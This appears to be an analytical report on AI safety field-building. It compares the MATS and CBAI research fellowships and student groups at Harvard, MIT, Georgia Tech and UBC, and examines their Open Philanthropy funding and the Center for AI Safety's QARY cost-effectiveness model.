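
MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. When recruiting for summer 2026, it had put the share in AI safety or security at about 80%. The figures may use different definitions or cover different cohorts, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that alumni are leaving. In an earlier MATS survey, 49% of alumni who discussed their job applications said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them credentials employers could recognise, and only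 8% said it hadn't contributed.

CBAI hasn't run its fellowship long enough to have a comparable figure, and so far it reports successes instead of rates. CBAI's *Research Program Associate, AI Safety* mentions a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS workshop, papers accepted at the ICLR conference, and fellows who joined Redwood Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. CBAI's call for spring applicants adds that first-cohort fellows founded a research group and presented reports to policymakers in Washington. These are good results for at most 15 people within a year, but they don't show how the other fellows did or how many would have done the same without the fellowship.

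Judging mostly by its job advertisements, CBAI seems to be moving from supporting students towards running a programme like MATS. It planned to run autumn, spring and summer terms, double the cohort and quadruple the staff, at a time when MATS was also moving to three terms a year. The 30 places listed for summer 2026 fit that plan. CBAI was recruiting a programme associate to work on mentor matching, selection and evaluation, and would judge the job by whether fellows publish papers and get positions at top research groups. But in early 2026 it was also hiring operations help for AISST and MAIA, and its fellows share workspace with those groups' members. This looks more like an expansion than a withdrawal from the student groups, though they will become a smaller part of CBAI's work if most of the new staff work on fellowships.

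The two programmes also compete. Both ran between June and August 2026, so nobody could do both in full. MATS paid $5,000 more and offered a better chance of a long extension. CBAI was more convenient for people who studied or worked near Boston and may have been easier to get into, though its acceptance rate is not public. The market is also crowded. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from AI safety research programmes in 2026.

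### Should groups run research themselves?

Organisers at OASIS voted 7 to 5 that research projects are generally a good activity for people who have finished the introductory course, and six of them wanted to discuss it further. Organisers from 13 groups contributed to the wider exercise, which is a useful record of what experienced organisers believed in 2024. But a two-vote majority among about 15 people is weak evidence, and nobody compared outcomes for students in groups with and without projects.

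Organisers reported that groups that had tried research in-house had "at most mixed success". Some argued that a group has no particular advantage in teaching basic research skills unless it has very able graduate students, and that undergraduates can often find a better first project in a university lab. The organisers generally agreed on sending members to SPAR, MARS or MATS, which would free the group to do things that only work locally.

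One reason to run projects is to keep capable students, since a reading group can't hold their interest forever. After autumn 2022, HAIST and MAIA thought they should have done more to get existing members into research during term. The organiser who advised against unmentored projects that year also thought about an hour a week from a mentor was plenty for a project group.

Even CBAI's fellows get only one or two hours a week with a mentor, so mentor time may not be the main thing a student group lacks. The fellows also work full-time, have a research manager to turn to when the mentor is away, and have come through a selection process. Students fitting a project around four courses have none of this unless their group provides it, which would largely explain the mixed results.

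Sending members to outside programmes made more sense in 2024 than it does now. SPAR receives 6,000 applications for perhaps 500 or 600 places, so a group that refers ten members can expect most of them to be rejected. Groups can instead run short, intensive technical training. The OASIS organisers preferred this format to weekly meetings by 6 votes to 2, and the Harvard organiser thought machine learning training was almost as valuable as research and much easier to do well. The training needs organisers who can help participants debug their code.

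AISST and MAIA can run courses while CBAI runs research, so the two groups would not have to choose between them if enough of their members got into CBAI's fellowship. However, the fellowship can take only a small fraction of the groups' several hundred members, because it has 15 to 30 places a term and is open to applicants from well beyond Harvard and MIT.

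## What the supported model costs and what it achieves

Most of CBAI's money comes from Open Philanthropy, which publishes the grants it recommends. The table lists grants that appear on Open Philanthropy's website, on the website of its main donor, Good Ventures, or in the Longterm Wiki's copy of Open Philanthropy's descriptions.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 (two grants) | Machine learning bootcamps and a student research programme | Open Philanthropy; date from the Longterm Wiki |
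| Early 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including both student groups | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2023 | $151,678 | Office for the Harvard group | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | $143,751 | Office for MAIA | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for university organisers | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach at Harvard | Good Ventures |
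| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's operating costs and office | Good Ventures |
| After August 2023 | $66,950 | Workshop for university organisers | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $78,000 | Workshop for university organisers | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of AISST and MAIA | Good Ventures |
| Undated | $42,807 | Cybersecurity bootcamp | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | Conference on artificial general intelligence, run by AISST members with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center | Longterm Wiki |
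| 2025 | $350,000 | First summer research fellowship | Good Ventures |

These add up to about $4.02 million, of which about $2.63 million was specifically for the two student groups. The list is probably incomplete, because Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which compiles tax filings, shows a $180,000 payment for a cybersecurity bootcamp in 2024 that matches nothing in the table.

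The filings are a better guide to CBAI's annual costs. According to Grantable, it took in $1.50 million and spent $1.13 million in 2023, then took in $1.97 million and spent $1.11 million in 2024. If all the 2024 spending had gone to AISST and MAIA, it would have come to about $550,000 per group, but the true figure must be lower because the spending also covered bootcamps and workshops for organisers from elsewhere. CBAI's total costs have probably risen a lot since, because the fellowship only began in 2025 and CBAI planned a much larger team for 2026.

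Good Ventures lists two grants for the Oxford group, totalling £23,575 (about $30,500), for access to a shared office. The Harvard and MIT groups each got about five times as much for their offices, though the grants may cover different lengths of time. The Oxford total isn't comparable to CBAI's $4 million because it doesn't cover Oxford's courses, bootcamp or programme manager.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

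In *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building nonprofit, tried to estimate what this kind of spending achieves. One of the programmes it modelled was a composite of expensive groups at top universities, "similar to HAIST, MAIA, or SAIA". CAIS counted only technical research, so a student who goes into AI policy adds nothing to the estimated benefit.

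CAIS measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field. The scientist must be at peak productivity and working on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. CAIS scales other work up or down from there. It counts a professor's year as 10 scientist-years, for example, and a PhD student's or an engineer's as 0.1. For each participant, the formula is:

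QARYs = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × K(t) dt

S is the weight for the type of researcher and A is ability. The other terms change over a 60-year period. L is the amount of research the person does, R is its relevance, P is the person's productivity relative to their peak, D is the discount for later work, and K is the probability that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

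CAIS gives a simple example. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, who will graduate in two years and could then do research for 58 years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. With the programme they would work on adversarial robustness, and without it on something CAIS values at zero. If we ignore all the discounts, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs and the ten of them add 11.6. Dividing by $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number of years.)

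For the student group, CAIS started from similar assumptions and made them more realistic in stages. Using only the group's budget and number of students, the estimate was 180 QARYs. Adding the chances of getting various research jobs lowered it to 170, and adding ability and relevance raised it to 980. Allowing for lower productivity early in a career, people leaving AI, and the discount on later work then reduced it to 50. These last adjustments cut the estimate for undergraduate stipends about 50-fold but the group's only about 20-fold, because some of the group's members are PhD students who will be doing research soon.

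| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| CAIS's summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

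CAIS doesn't give a separate result for a group that hires more staff, but we can calculate how much more such a group would have to achieve. If the $350,000 group spent another $100,000 on staff, it would have to produce about 64 QARYs instead of 50, or 29% more, to get the same benefit per dollar (50 × 450/350). In autumn 2022, the introductory course at Harvard and MIT kept about 60 of its 130 students. If the benefit is proportional to the number who stay, the course would have had to keep about 77 with the new staff. If a group actually cost $550,000 and still produced 50 QARYs, it would produce about 90 per $1 million, roughly half the figure for funding a scientist.

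### How much the estimate depends on guesses

CAIS said that most of its inputs came from its own staff or from people who run such programmes, "second-hand following a short moment of thought", and that it then adjusted them for consistency. The most contentious input is the relevance of different research topics. According to CAIS, two plausible views about relevance could lead to estimates of the final impact that differ by a factor of 1,000.

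CAIS also tested less contentious inputs, such as students' job prospects and the programmes' fixed costs, and called the results "surprisingly stable (on log scale)". Nearly all of them changed by less than a factor of about three. The exception was the student group, whose result changed more when CAIS varied the relative weights of scientists and other researchers. A threefold change is small compared with the 30-fold gap between the student group and the Atlas Fellowship, so the model gives some reason to prefer the group to Atlas. It gives almost no reason to prefer funding a scientist to funding a student group, because the gap between them is only 1.2-fold.

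The figure for the scientist is also questionable, because it depends heavily on the person's assumed ability. CAIS assumed that the grant would move someone with ten times the average ability from research that CAIS values at zero to research ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. That makes 100 QARYs, which small discounts reduce to 84. A reader of the published code found every ability setting equal to one, and asked where the ten came from. With a scientist of average ability, the benefit would be 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, and the student group would look eight times better. CAIS gave the group's undergraduates roughly average ability and its PhD students 1.5 times the average, so the comparison assumes that a funder is much better at finding exceptional people than a student group is.

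The group's rank among the four student programmes also depends on the discount rate. The group ranks first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones. CAIS treated research as losing 20% of its value for each year of delay, since early work can shape a small, fast-growing field. At that rate, a year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. CAIS thought 30% was also plausible, which would raise the six years to about 17. Others might argue that the most useful safety work will need more advanced models than exist today, in which case later research could be worth more.

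### Results at Georgia Tech and British Columbia

Nobody has published a figure for the QARYs that a real group produced. The closest evidence is what groups report about their members, and two student-run groups have reported this in some detail.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative calls 2025–26 an "outlier year". More than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs, including at MATS, METR and Meta's alignment team. The group had 50 to 100 active members and accepted over 150 people into its introductory courses. By the end of the courses, the policy sections were at 85% of their starting size and the technical sections were at 50%, close to the 46% at Harvard and MIT in 2022.

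Its attempts to move members on to more advanced work mostly failed. Organisers supplied ideas and mentoring for six research projects and expect only two to produce something publishable, both much later than planned. Both participants and organisers ran short of time. About 40 people joined groups that worked through a technical curriculum with little supervision, and two are still involved.

The Georgia Tech organisers did not report a budget. In 2024–25 they were volunteers with some money from Open Philanthropy, and the university has since given the group a free conference room. Its costs are probably far below $550,000 a year, so 15 placements look like very good value. But this was its best year, and Georgia Tech is a large technical university with many suitable students.

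The founders of the group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) were less pleased with their results. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh write that they had hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety in their first year. About 50 people joined their programmes. They know of about seven former participants who now work in the field, and guess that the group contributed to some of those career choices. Josh had expected more, because he believed students gave their careers so little thought that strong arguments about AI risk would change many of their plans.

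He tested this by asking participants in the technical course to rate, from one to five, how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 after the first session, from 22 responses, and 3.69 after the last, from 16. This small rise may not reflect any change of mind, since the responses were anonymous and six fewer people answered the second time. If the missing six had averaged about 2.7 at the start, their absence could explain the whole rise.

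Georgia Tech's placements and UBC's survey are compatible, because a seven-week course may do little to change people's plans even if a group helps its few most enthusiastic members get jobs.

### Cost per new researcher

Funders can also divide a programme's cost by the number of new researchers it produces. Arb Research, a consultancy, estimated $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher for AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects part-time and online. To match that range, CAIS's $350,000 student group would need to produce 12 to 29 new researchers a year, and a $550,000 group would need 18 to 46. Georgia Tech's 15 placements would be enough if its group cost less than $180,000 by the low estimate or $450,000 by the high one. But this assumes that every placement produced a researcher who would not otherwise have become one, which is very unlikely because some placements were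 in policy.

The usual reply is that programmes at different stages complement each other. A student may hear about AI safety from a campus group, do a first project at AI Safety Camp and then spend three months at MATS, and all three can count the same person as a success. Producing that researcher costs the sum of what all three spent. CBAI's first fellowship alone cost Open Philanthropy about $23,000 for each of its 15 places. A low cost per researcher at a later stage isn't a reason to close the campus groups if they supply many of the applicants, so it is worth finding out how many they supply.

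### Whether the students would have come anyway

If a group's best members would have entered the field without it, their jobs aren't part of the difference it made. There is some evidence of this at Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, where almost all the members who completed competitive fellowships, or who seem likely to stay in the field, had expressed interest early on. Most of the newcomers on BlueDot's 2022 course had also expressed interest early on.

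However, an interested student can still fail to find a mentor, or take a job at a bank. The Georgia Tech organisers think personal conversations make the difference, and recall inviting one student, Parv, to dinner. He became an organiser within about a week, later did a research fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. A commenter on their report, who now works on AI safety full-time, says the group played a substantial part in introducing them to it. These stories make it plausible that the group had an effect, but nobody knows what either person would have done at a university without one.

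Groups could get better evidence by comparing the applicants they accept with those they reject. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech had 150 applications for its technical course and accepted about 58. The organisers say that selection is noisy and that they missed several great applicants for lack of capacity. In two or three years, they could check how many accepted and rejected applicants work in AI safety. The accepted students were presumably somewhat stronger, so the comparison would overstate the course's effect, but it would still be much better than counting successes. A group could remove most of that bias by choosing at random among borderline applicants.

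### Whether undergraduates have time to contribute

An undergraduate may take years to become a useful researcher, by which time AI systems could be doing much of the research. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025), Yixiong and Parv proposed that their group at Georgia Tech do less to recruit undergraduates and more for graduate students. They thought a good first-year student would need at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, whereas most graduate students would only have to refocus their research.

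An organiser at the University of Chicago replied that giving very junior students their first research experience was among the most valuable things a group could do. It might bring a job at a safety organisation about a year closer, though getting there would still take at least three years. The organiser admitted to thinking fast AI progress less likely than most organisers do, but argued that university groups have more influence if there are at least five years to prepare. Students who expect less time often drop out anyway, as three had at Chicago. Georgia Tech's organisers answered that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with them had no previous exposure to research. They thought a first publication in AI safety mattered more.

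Developments since then favour the Georgia Tech side. METR has reported that the length of software tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for the 16 months between an MIT student's first reading group and a place at MATS, the tasks would become about 20 times longer. The Chicago organiser's argument is a good reason to train undergraduates rather than do nothing, since the training would be useful if progress is slow. It is a weaker reason to choose them over graduate students, who could contribute whether progress is fast or slow.

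Georgia Tech still teaches many undergraduates. For the technical course in autumn 2025, it accepted about a quarter of undergraduate applicants and half of master's and PhD applicants. In spring, when fewer people applied, it accepted over three-quarters of each group. It may have favoured graduate students when places were scarce, or those applicants may just have been better qualified.

### Whether paid staff solve the turnover problem

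Student organisers graduate and take much of what they know with them. Lucy and Josh started the UBC group in their final year, knowing they would soon leave, but still found it hard to identify successors. Only one participant from the first term's course wanted to help teach the next. They also constantly struggled to book rooms, and Josh forgot to repeat his survey in the second term. Paid staff could help with all of this, and good records would also make it easier for a group to show that its staff are worth the money.

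Students can do some of it themselves. Yixiong and Parv advise groups to write guides for every recurring task. Their group now pairs new organisers with experienced ones and gives candidates for operations work a two-week trial before choosing among them. Staff also leave. CBAI's 2024 filing, as summarised by Grantable, lists a treasurer who worked 40 hours a week until June and a successor who worked five. Other employees may have taken over the rest of the work, but a nonprofit with a small staff can lose its experience about as quickly as a student committee can.

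Staff help most when they free experienced organisers to spend time with promising members. They are less likely to keep student research projects from failing, because participants at Georgia Tech were short of time too.

### One funder and one movement

Tax filings suggest that virtually all of CBAI's income in 2023 and 2024 traces back to Open Philanthropy's decisions. According to Grantable, three organisations gave CBAI a total of $3.53 million in those years, slightly more than the revenue it reported. Two of them, Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, have an obvious connection to Open Philanthropy. The largest donor was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable funds for other donors. Its 2024 payment of $1,849,420 exactly equals the sum of three grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, and its 2023 payment of $550,000 equals another.

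CBAI had $1.36 million in assets at the end of 2024, enough for about 15 months at that year's rate of spending. The money would run out much sooner with the larger team planned for 2026, and some of it was presumably reserved for the student groups. Switching to a student-run model would not remove the risk, since Open Philanthropy also funded the groups at Georgia Tech and UBC, but support from universities might remove it. Besides its free room, Georgia Tech's group has verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to contribute to an AI safety research centre, and a dean's approval to go ahead.

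The funder and many organisers have long been close to effective altruism. An effective altruism opportunities board lists CBAI's *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)* and tags it as a route to "Direct/increased engagement with EA". CBAI may not have chosen the tag, but it could put off students like those who avoided Stanford's effective altruism club. By contrast, AISST's conference with the Berkman Klein Center was meant to bring in policymakers and public intellectuals as well as researchers.

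UBC's group tried a broader appeal from the start, welcoming people worried about bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as human extinction. Those mainly concerned with extinction were soon outnumbered by members who wanted to talk more about present-day harms, which the founders had not intended. Lucy and Josh advise anyone who wants to focus on catastrophic risks to start small, establish that focus in the group's culture and only then expand. That would avoid the tug-of-war they describe, but newcomers would have less chance of changing the views of a group that had already decided which risks matter most.
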